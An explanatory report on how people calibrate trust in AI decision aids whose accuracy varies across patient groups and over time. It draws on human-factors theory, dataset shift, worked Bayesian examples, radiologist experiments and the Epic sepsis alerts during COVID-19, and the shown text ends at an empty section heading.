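# Trust in AI decision support when accuracy varies by task, population and time

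## What it means to trust an AI system for one task and at one time

Decision support is software that gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Examples include a hospital program that warns a nurse of possible sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a computer weather forecast used by a forecaster, and a chatbot asked which of two answers is right. Such systems are seldom equally good at everything. A program can be accurate for adults but poor for children, or accurate one winter but poor the next, so the user has to decide each time how much weight to give it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, were treating this as a problem of trust long before current AI.

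Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, distinguish decision aids, whose prompts a user can follow or reject, from systems that take over the task, such as self-driving cars. A passenger more or less has to trust the whole car or stay out of it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) contrasts this with decision support, where users have to judge case by case. They can, at least in principle, trust the advice about one patient and not about the next.

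### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as the attitude that a system will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and most of the field still uses this definition. They distinguished trust from reliance, which is the behaviour of following the system's output. They took the distinction from a model in social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may doubt the controller but use it anyway because they have even less confidence in manual control.

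Trust influences how much people rely on an AI system but does not determine it. In an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in the system and their tendency to follow its recommendations, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in reliance. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. They expressed high trust in human experts but relied on them little.

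Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found the same split under controlled conditions. Undergraduates discussed five science and reasoning questions with an AI assistant and learned the right answer after each conversation. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four. At the end, these students rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61% of them had switched to its answer on the fifth question, compared with about 40% expected by chance. The rating came after the fifth conversation, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison. For the fifth question, the researchers chose one that each student was very unsure about. This probably explains much of the result, because people with no better basis for an answer may follow an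 adviser they think badly of.

Over-reliance means following advice that the user should have rejected. In Lee and See's example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that the user should have followed, as when operators in some paper mills refused automated controllers that could have helped them.

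A trust questionnaire cannot detect either error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice, explains that people may report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them. Counting how often people agree with the system is not enough either, since they may have reached the same answer alone. Ten of the experiments therefore recorded each user's answer before showing the advice. They then measured how often users switched when they were wrong and the system was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right and the system was wrong. A person who does well on both measures is telling good advice from bad rather than simply deferring.

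Scoring reliance this way can count sensible decisions as errors. Someone who follows a system that is right 95 times in 100 will be scored as over-relying on it five times, though following it may have been sensible every time. Lee and See accept that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be bad. Whether it is appropriate depends on how accurate the system is compared with the user on that kind of case, and therefore on how well the user's trust matches that relative accuracy.

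### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use four terms to describe the match between trust and capability. One of them, calibration, is how closely the level of trust matches what the system can do. They graph it with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust equals capability on the diagonal, points above it represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. If a navigation app's arrival times are right about nine times in ten, a driver who expects that accuracy is on the diagonal.

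Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. It is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Suppose the driver has used three navigation apps, one excellent, one middling and one bad, and trusts them all about equally. If that level of trust suits the middling app, it will be right on average, so the driver can look well calibrated across the three while trusting the excellent app too little and the bad one too much.

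The other two terms concern what trust attaches to. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person trusts particular functions or modes of a system rather than the system as a whole. The driver who follows the app's directions but ignores its speed-limit display after seeing it go wrong shows high functional specificity. In experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a fault in one automatic controller lowered people's trust in that controller but not in similar, independent controllers. How specific their trust was depended on the information they had and on their goals.

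Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in a system's capability. When it is high, trust moves with moment-to-moment fluctuations; when it is low, trust reflects only long-run changes. A driver who stops believing the arrival times when snow starts to fall, and believes them again once the roads are clear, shows high temporal specificity. The word "temporal" is a little misleading, because Lee and See explicitly include the adjustments people should make when a new situation changes the system's capability, even if little time has passed. The term therefore covers changes caused by a pandemic, such as those affecting a sepsis alert built before COVID-19.

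Low temporal specificity works as a delay, and Lee and See report some mathematics for it. In work on process control by Lee and Moray in 1994, a time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in operators' reliance. The dynamics resemble a first-order differential equation, which in its simplest form is

dT/dt = (C − T) / τ

where T is trust, C is the system's capability on the same scale, and τ (the time constant) sets how slowly trust catches up. After a sudden change in capability, about 37% of the gap remains once a time τ has passed. Suppose τ is a week and the system's accuracy drops for three days. By the time accuracy recovers, trust has fallen only about a third of the way. The user has trusted the system too much for three days and will now trust it too little for some days more. If good and bad spells alternate faster than that, trust hovers near the average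 and is right for neither.

That equation also depends on the user being able to see how well the system is doing. Plant operators usually can, but people asking a chatbot about something they do not know usually cannot. When Jones and colleagues stopped telling participants the right answers, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. Without outcome feedback (information on whether the advice was right), the track record had no detectable benefit.

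The four terms are still in use, and *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) restates them for AI programming tools. But applying functional specificity to groups of patients, or to kinds of case, extends what Lee and See meant by it. They wrote about functions, sub-functions and modes, which are parts of a machine that a designer has separated and usually named. A sepsis alert performs the same function for a patient of 30 and a patient of 85. If it is accurate for only one of them, nothing on the machine shows the difference, and the user has to learn about it elsewhere. The extension is reasonable, since in both cases the user needs to trust the system for some things and not for others. But the evidence that people distinguish between separate controllers does not show that they can distinguish between categories of case that the machine does not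 mark.

### How a model's accuracy comes to vary

Much of the variation comes from dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is now used on. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard types. X stands for the model's inputs and Y for the outcome it predicts. P(X) is the mix of inputs, P(Y) is how common each outcome is, and P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs.

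In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a model trained mostly on younger patients may start to receive older ones, whom it had few chances to learn from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

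Label shift, also called prevalence shift, is a change in how common an outcome is, P(Y), while the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. For example, a disease may be rarer at a second hospital but cause the same symptoms. The model will then raise more false alarms for every true one, because a smaller share of that hospital's patients have the disease.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. When doctors revise a treatment protocol, patients with the same readings as last year's can have different outcomes. The relationship also changes when the outcome is redefined. The Sepsis-3 criteria replaced the signs of inflammation used in Sepsis-2 with signs of failing organs, so a model built on the old records was predicting something that doctors no longer called sepsis.

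Other weaknesses are present from the start, such as those caused by sparse or biased training data. If some people struggle to get hospital care, few of them will appear in hospital records, and a model trained on those records will have little data on patients like them. A system's advice can also change when the world has not, because the developer may replace the model. OpenAI has since deprecated GPT-4.5, the model that Jones and colleagues used, so what their participants learned about its behavior may not hold for a successor.

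Butler and colleagues think that shifts in healthcare more often than not combine several types, and they open with a hypothetical example that shows how hard the cause can be to find. A sepsis model is very accurate at the hospital that developed it but inaccurate at another. Investigators see that the inputs differ between the two hospitals, so they apply the usual correction of giving more weight to training cases that resemble the new patients. This barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment and the same patient would produce different numbers at each. The remedy is to recalibrate the measurements. The problem extends beyond purpose-built medical models, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same three categories of shift to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots.

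### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Developers commonly describe a model with one figure, such as "91% accurate". That figure is an average of the model's accuracy on each kind of case, weighted by that kind's share of the test data. A model that is right on 95% of common cases and 55% of unusual ones, tested on nine common cases for every unusual one, has an overall accuracy of 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91%. A user who trusts it at 91% trusts it slightly too little on common cases and far too much on unusual ones, where it does little better than a coin toss if there are only two possible answers. If unusual cases grow to 40% of the total, overall accuracy falls to 79%, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of case has not changed.

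Overall accuracy can also stay the same while the advice gets worse. An alert that catches 90% of patients who have a disease and correctly passes over 90% of those who do not is 90% accurate however common the disease is. But the share of its alarms that are correct falls from about 69% when one patient in five has the disease to about 16% when one in fifty does. This drop affects the nurse who responds to the alarms, but it does not show up in the overall accuracy.

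According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), much of the empirical work still measures trust with one overall self-report, although calibration compares trust with a system's actual capability under the conditions users meet. One overall score does not show whether a person trusts a system more for some cases than for others, and judging whether they should requires more than one overall accuracy figure.

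Experiments that measure reliance do better on that point because they record what people did case by case, but few of them let the system change. In a search that ran to December 2025, Raees and Papangelis found that research mostly measures reliance in one-off interactions and less often examines situations in which a system's performance and its users' reliance shift over time. They add that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers and about a third simulated the AI, so it is risky to apply the results to a hospital ward or a forecasting office. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that recent reviews find no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions.

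## A worked example: when to rely, by group and by date

The simplest rule for using an AI adviser is to follow it when it is more likely than the user to be right about that kind of case at that time. Otherwise, users should keep their own answer. If the AI is right 70% of the time, a user who is right 60% of the time should follow it, but one who is right 80% of the time should not.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give a formal version. The user sees the case, forms an answer, sees the AI's answer and picks one of the two. The user should follow the AI when

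E[S(AI's answer, truth) | v] > E[S(own answer, truth) | v]

where S is the payoff from an answer, v is everything the user can see, and E is the average to expect given v. Guo and colleagues then compare real users with two reference points. The baseline is the payoff from picking one adviser, either the AI or oneself, and following it on every case. The benchmark is the payoff to a perfectly rational user who chooses case by case. The gap between them is the most that selective reliance can add, and in some settings it is small.

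The formula uses payoffs because errors are seldom equally harmful. Suppose that in 100 cases an AI misses eight diseases and raises two false alarms, while a doctor misses three and raises nine false alarms. The AI is more accurate, at 90% against 88%. But if a miss does twice as much harm as a false alarm, the AI's errors do 18 units of harm and the doctor's do 15, so the doctor is the better adviser. That two-to-one ratio is realistic, since Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues inferred it from the treatment decisions of the typical radiologist in their experiment (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). At that ratio, a doctor should act on any finding with a probability above one third.

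A user can sometimes be more accurate than either the AI or their own judgment alone by choosing when to rely on each. Take an AI that is right 92% of the time and a user who is right 75% of the time. If the user has only a yes-or-no answer and no sense of how reliable it is, they should defer to the AI whenever the two disagree, and their judgment adds nothing. Now suppose that in one case in five the user notices something decisive and is right 98% of the time, while the AI is still right in 92% of those cases. A user who overrules the AI only in those cases will be right 93.2% of the time overall. This gain depends on users knowing which of their own judgments are reliable.

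### Two groups of cases

Now suppose group A makes up 95% of the cases and group B the other 5%. The AI is right on 92% of group A and 52% of group B, so its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%. Without the AI, the user is right on 75% of the cases in each group.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use own judgment | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always follow the AI | 92% | 52% | 90% |
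| Follow the AI for group A only | 92% | 75% | 91.15% |

Telling the groups apart raises overall accuracy by only 1.15 percentage points (last column), but the whole gain falls on group B. In 10,000 cases, 500 belong to that group, and errors among them drop from 240 to 125. An organisation that looks only at the overall figure could reasonably tell its staff to follow the AI every time, and people in group B would then face 115 more errors than if staff told the groups apart.

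The user also has to overrule the AI on the right cases. Someone who overrules it on a random 5% of cases will be right 89.25% of the time, which is worse than always following it. Guo and colleagues divide such losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. Most of this user's shortfall is discrimination loss, which advice to "trust the AI a bit less" would not reduce.

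This example assumes that the AI's 52% accuracy for group B is known, but such figures are hard to get for small groups. Suppose a hospital has checked 20 group B cases and the AI was right on 14. The observed rate is 70%, but by a standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The user's 75% is well within that range, so the 20 cases do not establish whether the AI or the user is more accurate. An AI with a true accuracy of 52% would get 14 or more right about one time in twelve. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points either way would take about 320 checked cases from group B. Since only one case in 20 belongs to that group, the hospital would need roughly 6,500 cases overall to get that many.

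Statisticians often deal with this by borrowing strength, which means pulling the estimate for a small group towards what they know from larger ones. A simple version is

estimate = w × (group's own rate) + (1 − w) × (overall rate), with w = n / (n + k)

where n is the number of checked cases in the group and k is larger the more alike the groups usually are. With n = 20 and k = 20, the two rates get equal weight, and the estimate for group B is halfway between 70% and 90%, at 80%. As checked cases accumulate, the group's own record takes over. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) compares several more elaborate methods of this kind for judging AI systems on groups of 25 cases or fewer.

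Because the 80% estimate is higher than the user's own 75%, the user follows the AI on group B, where it is little better than a coin toss. Removing luck from the sample would not fully fix this, since 20 cases at the true 52% would still give a blended estimate of 71%. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) states that one such method assumes small groups resemble large ones in whatever drives accuracy. Group B matters in this example because it breaks that assumption.

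In simulated clinical trials reported in *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024), estimating each subgroup from its own data alone gave the largest errors on average, so borrowing from other subgroups usually helped. But borrowing introduced bias for subgroups in which the treatment actually worked differently. With one borrowing method, the 95% intervals for those subgroups contained the true value only 77% of the time. The trials concerned treatment effects, not AI accuracy, but the same arithmetic applies. A sensible compromise is to borrow from groups that are similar for a stated reason, such as the same scanner or age band, and to report the group's own raw count beside the blended figure.

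### A fall in accuracy

For the time example, suppose the AI's accuracy was 90% but may have dropped to 70%, below the user's own 75%. The user initially puts the chance of a drop at 5%, then checks cases one at a time against the correct answer. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update that probability.

It is easiest to work in odds. A 5% suspicion is odds of 1 to 19, and a 95% suspicion is odds of 19 to 1, so the odds have to grow by a factor of 19 × 19 = 361. Each checked case multiplies them by how much more likely the result is after a fall than before it:

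- A wrong answer has a probability of 30% after a fall and 10% before, so it multiplies the odds by 3.
- A right answer has a probability of 70% after a fall and 90% before, so it multiplies the odds by 0.78.

Six wrong answers in a row would be enough, but an AI that is right 70% of the time will seldom oblige. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If accuracy really has fallen, the average gain per checked case is

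0.3 × ln 3 + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.330 − 0.176 = 0.154

and the distance to cover is ln 361 = 5.89. Dividing one by the other gives about 38 checked cases on average. (The exact average is slightly higher, because the last wrong answer usually carries the odds past the mark.) If the user learns the outcome of only one case in ten, about 380 cases go by. If the fall affects only group B, which is one case in 20, the wait is about 7,700.

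These numbers are optimistic because the example assumes that the user keeps a perfect count and knows that accuracy is either 90% or 70%. It also assumes that the tenth of outcomes the user learns is a random sample, which is often untrue in medicine. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, doctors order follow-up tests based on their initial diagnosis, so outcomes are least likely to be known for cases that neither the AI nor the doctor flagged.

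The harm from the delay depends on how far the AI's accuracy has fallen. Following an AI that is right 70% of the time, when one could be right 75% of the time alone, adds five errors per 100 cases. That is about two extra errors over 38 cases and 19 over 380. A fall to 40% would do much more harm per case, but by the same calculation it would take only about eight checked cases to detect, if anyone is checking. Small falls can go undetected for a long time while the extra errors accumulate.

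### Reacting late and reacting to noise

A user could shorten the delay by acting on weaker evidence, but would then sometimes abandon an AI that has not changed. Someone who gives up after a single error will drop a 90% accurate system within ten cases about 65% of the time. Waiting for three errors in ten cases reduces that to 7%, but detects a fall to 70% accuracy in only 62% of ten-case batches. Waiting for eight errors in a batch of 40 lowers the false alarm rate to 4% and raises the detection rate to 94%, but the user must wait for 40 checked cases.

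A user who abandons an AI that is still 90% accurate makes 15 extra errors per 100 cases, three times as many as a user who stays with one that has fallen to 70%. If p is the probability of a fall, the AI's expected accuracy is 0.9 − 0.2p, which drops below the user's 75% when p passes 75%. The user in the example should therefore stop following the AI once p reaches 75%, which takes about 26 checked cases. Stopping at 20% or waiting for 95% would lead to more errors on average.

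The greatest temporal specificity is therefore not always best. When the evidence is noisy and real changes are rare, trust that moves with every success and failure mostly tracks luck. The same quick reactions would be right if the AI changed often and its errors were obvious. Users can also react sooner when they have another reason to expect a change, such as a notice that the developer has replaced the model, because the notice raises their starting suspicion. At a starting suspicion of 50%, a user needs only about seven checked cases to reach 75%.

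### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

Agarwal and colleagues tested how well experts do this kind of weighing. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert trained on about 224,000 X-rays, gave a probability for each possible finding. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. Some radiologists read the same patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. Since many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

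The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own would have been more accurate than 86% of them. In practice, seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not change their average accuracy, although clinical history did improve it.

The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it gave a mid-range probability. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been correctly confident that nothing was there. More information should never make a perfectly rational radiologist worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the predictions with their own judgment incorrectly.

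To find out how, the researchers fitted a model of belief updating:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (log of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds from own reading)

An ideal reader has b = d = 1. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. With b that low, a prediction that should multiply the odds of disease by nine would move a radiologist as if it multiplied them by less than two. Distrust does not seem to explain this, because only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate.

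However, Agarwal and colleagues prove that a reader whose only fault is giving the AI too little weight still ends up better off. The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Both are based on the same image, so the radiologist has already taken into account part of what the AI reports. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients and the AI puts its probability at 30%, which taken alone is a warning. If the radiologist has already noticed the same faint shadow, and such shadows usually lead the AI to a figure of 60%, then 30% is reassuring. In about 22% of assessments, ignoring this overlap would push a reader in the wrong direction, and on those assessments the AI's predictions did make the radiologists worse.

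The practical conclusion resembles the group rule, but sorts cases by the AI's confidence. For the radiological finding the researchers examined most closely, the best policy left confident predictions to the AI and gave uncertain cases to a radiologist. Even when the researchers weighted missed diagnoses very heavily, radiologists handled only 51% of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. This result assumes that radiologists combine evidence as those in the experiment did. If they combined it correctly, far more cases would go to a radiologist with AI assistance. The experiment did not test whether long practice or training would teach them to do so, and the researchers leave open whether the result applies to generative AI.

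Martin (2026) reanalysed the data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* and found that, among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence in their own diagnoses matched their accuracy improved more with the AI. The association is modest (about half a percentage point for a typical difference between radiologists), and it lost statistical significance in several of Martin's alternative analyses. The rule compares the user's accuracy with the AI's, so a user who misjudges their own accuracy will apply it badly even with perfect information about the AI.

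Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, used hospital records to follow 389 radiologists at one health system who worked with an AI tool to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned from later outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have grown used to deferring, and agreement rates alone cannot show which. After five years, some radiologists still rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all of them, and it is unlikely that both habits were right for the same tool.

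### How people react to signs of change

The closest test of the time half of the rule is a set of experiments that did not involve AI. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) showed people a series of red and blue balls drawn by a computer. The computer started with an urn of mostly red balls and could switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones at any point. Participants knew the mix in each urn and the chance of a switch before each draw, so they had all the information they needed to apply Bayes' rule.

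Both numbers matter. Suppose the first two balls are blue. If the urns are 60:40 and 40:60 and the chance of a switch is 5% per draw, the probability that a switch has happened is only 17%. If the urns are 90:10 and 10:90 and the chance is 10% per draw, it is 92%. Massey and Wu suspected that people would look mainly at the balls and pay too little attention to the system producing them, which they called system neglect. If so, people should tend to overreact when signals are noisy and change is rare, and underreact when signals are clear and change is common.

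The predicted pattern appeared in all three experiments. In the first, 40 people stated the probability of a switch after each ball. The second, with 32 people, used sequences chosen so that the correct final answer was about the same in every environment, and people's answers still erred in the predicted directions. In the third, 50 students earned nine cents each time they correctly predicted the colour of the next ball. They first bet on blue when the true probability of a switch averaged 11% in the noisiest and most stable environment, and 90% in the clearest and least stable one. The point at which it made sense to switch bets was 50% in both.

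Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, found the same pattern in 30 people. Participants treated a 1% chance of a switch as if it were 3.7% and a 10% chance as if it were 6.5%, so they treated a tenfold difference as less than twofold.

This suggests that people will tend to abandon a stable AI system after a few unlucky errors and be slow to notice when a frequently changing one has got worse. That is an extrapolation, and whether people overreact or underreact overall may depend on the task. Participants mostly underreacted when they stated probabilities in the first experiment, but overreacted on balance when they placed bets in the third. AI users also have less information than the participants had, because nobody tells them how often the system changes or how much a single error should count.

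Practice makes people slightly better at detecting change. In *Learning to Detect Change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) had 240 people complete 20 rounds in one unchanging environment and revealed the truth after each round. Participants' earnings rose from 84% to 87% of what a perfect Bayesian would have made. Most of the improvement came where signals were clear. People learned much less where the next signal often contradicted a sign of change, and in some environments they hardly learned at all. Li and colleagues suggest that organisations facing such conditions impose a waiting period before anyone reacts, or limit individual discretion by policy. In the example of an AI whose accuracy may have fallen from 90% to 70%, a fixed review after every 40 checked cases would do both.

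## Hospital sepsis alerts before and during COVID-19

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to US government figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Treatment works best early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that linked each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes, so clinicians often cannot tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. Many hospitals therefore run software that scans patients' records and warns staff about those at risk.

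Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released one such program, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018. Every 15 minutes, it combines many weighted items from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who heads the committee that oversees clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospitals, explains the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours (University of Michigan, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Michigan used 6, and many other hospitals use 5 or 6.

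A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. A threshold of 6 makes sense if missing a case does about 16 times as much harm as a false alarm (94 divided by 6). That calculation assumes that a score of 6 means a 6% chance of sepsis, and that a false alarm does no more harm on an overloaded ward than on a quiet one.

### What outside tests found

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the original version on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. With the threshold at 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

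Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong, Otles and colleagues found 0.63 and that the scores were a poor guide to patients' actual risk.

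Singh, who worked on the test, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. The company identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Such a model can do well by flagging patients whom clinicians already suspect of having sepsis. Dutta and colleagues cite a later evaluation that counted only scores from before treatment began. This lowered the original model's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

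Even before the pandemic, nurses had good reason to give an alert little weight. The absence of an alert was also weak evidence that a patient did not have sepsis. In the Michigan counts, 5.4% of stays without an alert involved sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all stays. The patient had sepsis and did not receive antibiotics promptly in only 183 of the 6,971 stays with an alert, about one in 38. In the others, either the patient did not have sepsis or clinicians treated it in time anyway.

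In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many small decision trees and can be tuned to a health system's own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the original's.

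These results may somewhat overstate the new version's performance, because staff could see its alerts during the test. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken cultures and given antibiotics, so an alert could be counted as correct because it had prompted those orders. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the new version without showing its alerts to staff during 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. At a threshold of 9, it caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of visits, and 11% of those flags were correct.

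That is about the same share of correct alerts as the original model had at Michigan, though the two tests used different patients and definitions of sepsis. The larger improvement is in what staff can conclude when there is no alert. By Dutta and colleagues' figures, about 0.7% of patients without an alert had sepsis, compared with 2.9% of all patients. Many of the patients were emergency visitors who soon went home, and a model can fairly easily identify such patients as not having sepsis. Still, a nurse who has learned to ignore the alerts could reasonably be somewhat reassured when there isn't one.

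### Differences between hospitals and wards

The model's accuracy also depends on the hospital. In *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes an analysis of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

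Tuning the second version to each health system did not remove these differences. Wong, Currey and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.82 at Michigan, a large specialist centre, and 0.92 at MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland that takes patients whether or not they can pay. They think the model is probably better at spotting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that develop in hospital. The score cutoff that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a nurse moving between them would have to relearn what a score of 20 meant.

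Accuracy also varies within a hospital system. In predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Almost everyone in intensive care is at high risk, so patients are harder to tell apart. Functional specificity should be easier to achieve across wards than for differences the machine doesn't indicate, because nurses always know which ward they are on, but they would still need to be told how accurate the alert is there.

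### The pause in April 2020

As COVID-19 patients began to fill Michigan's hospitals, nurses reported that sepsis alerts had increased to a level that felt untenable. The university paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the volume of alerts matched the nurses' reports. They collected scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan, and aligned the records by the week of the first COVID-19 case. They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

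| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%. This confirmed what the nurses had noticed and showed that it extended well beyond Michigan. The share of patients with an alert rose at most of the larger hospitals, while the change varied more among the smaller ones.

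### What the alert counts can show

Part of the rise in the share came from a fall in the number of patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and people who come in for planned surgery are usually less ill than other patients. If none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, including them would give the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. Their absence can therefore account for no more than about five of the 11 percentage points by which the share rose.

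The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, a less accurate model, or both. Many patients were certainly sicker. Wong, Cao and colleagues cite evidence that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave either needed a transfer to intensive care or died. A model that checks for signs of organ failure should raise more alerts for such patients.

The researchers did not measure the alerts' accuracy, which could have fallen or risen during the pandemic. If 12% of alerts were correct before the pandemic, as in the earlier Michigan test, there would have been about 114 correct alerts a day. The share of correct alerts would then have fallen to 8% if all 410 extra daily alerts were false, or risen to 23% if half of them were correct.

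Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, are more definite. They call the alerts "spurious" and say that dataset shift had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is plausible, because a model trained to associate fever with bacterial infection will make errors when wards are full of people with viral fevers. But their letter gives no measurements. It appeared four months before the study of 24 hospitals, which Singh also co-wrote and which presents dataset shift only as a possible cause of the increase.

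Accuracy did fall in hospital models that predict death after surgery. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* reports that, at a single hospital, the trade-off between catching deaths and avoiding false alarms got much worse during the first wave, though the AUROC of some models barely changed. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, every type of automatically built model tested got worse at the same task, and using only the most recent data did not make the models more robust. These results make it more believable that the sepsis model lost accuracy, but they cannot show how much.

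A correct alert could also have become less useful. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that hospitals had designed many of their responses to sepsis around bacterial infections. COVID-19 can cause organ failure that meets a definition of sepsis, but antibiotics do not act on the virus. An alert for such a patient would count as correct in an accuracy test but still lead the nurse through steps meant for a different disease. When to rely on an AI depends on the consequences of following or ignoring it, and these can change even if its accuracy does not.

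### Was the pause good judgement?

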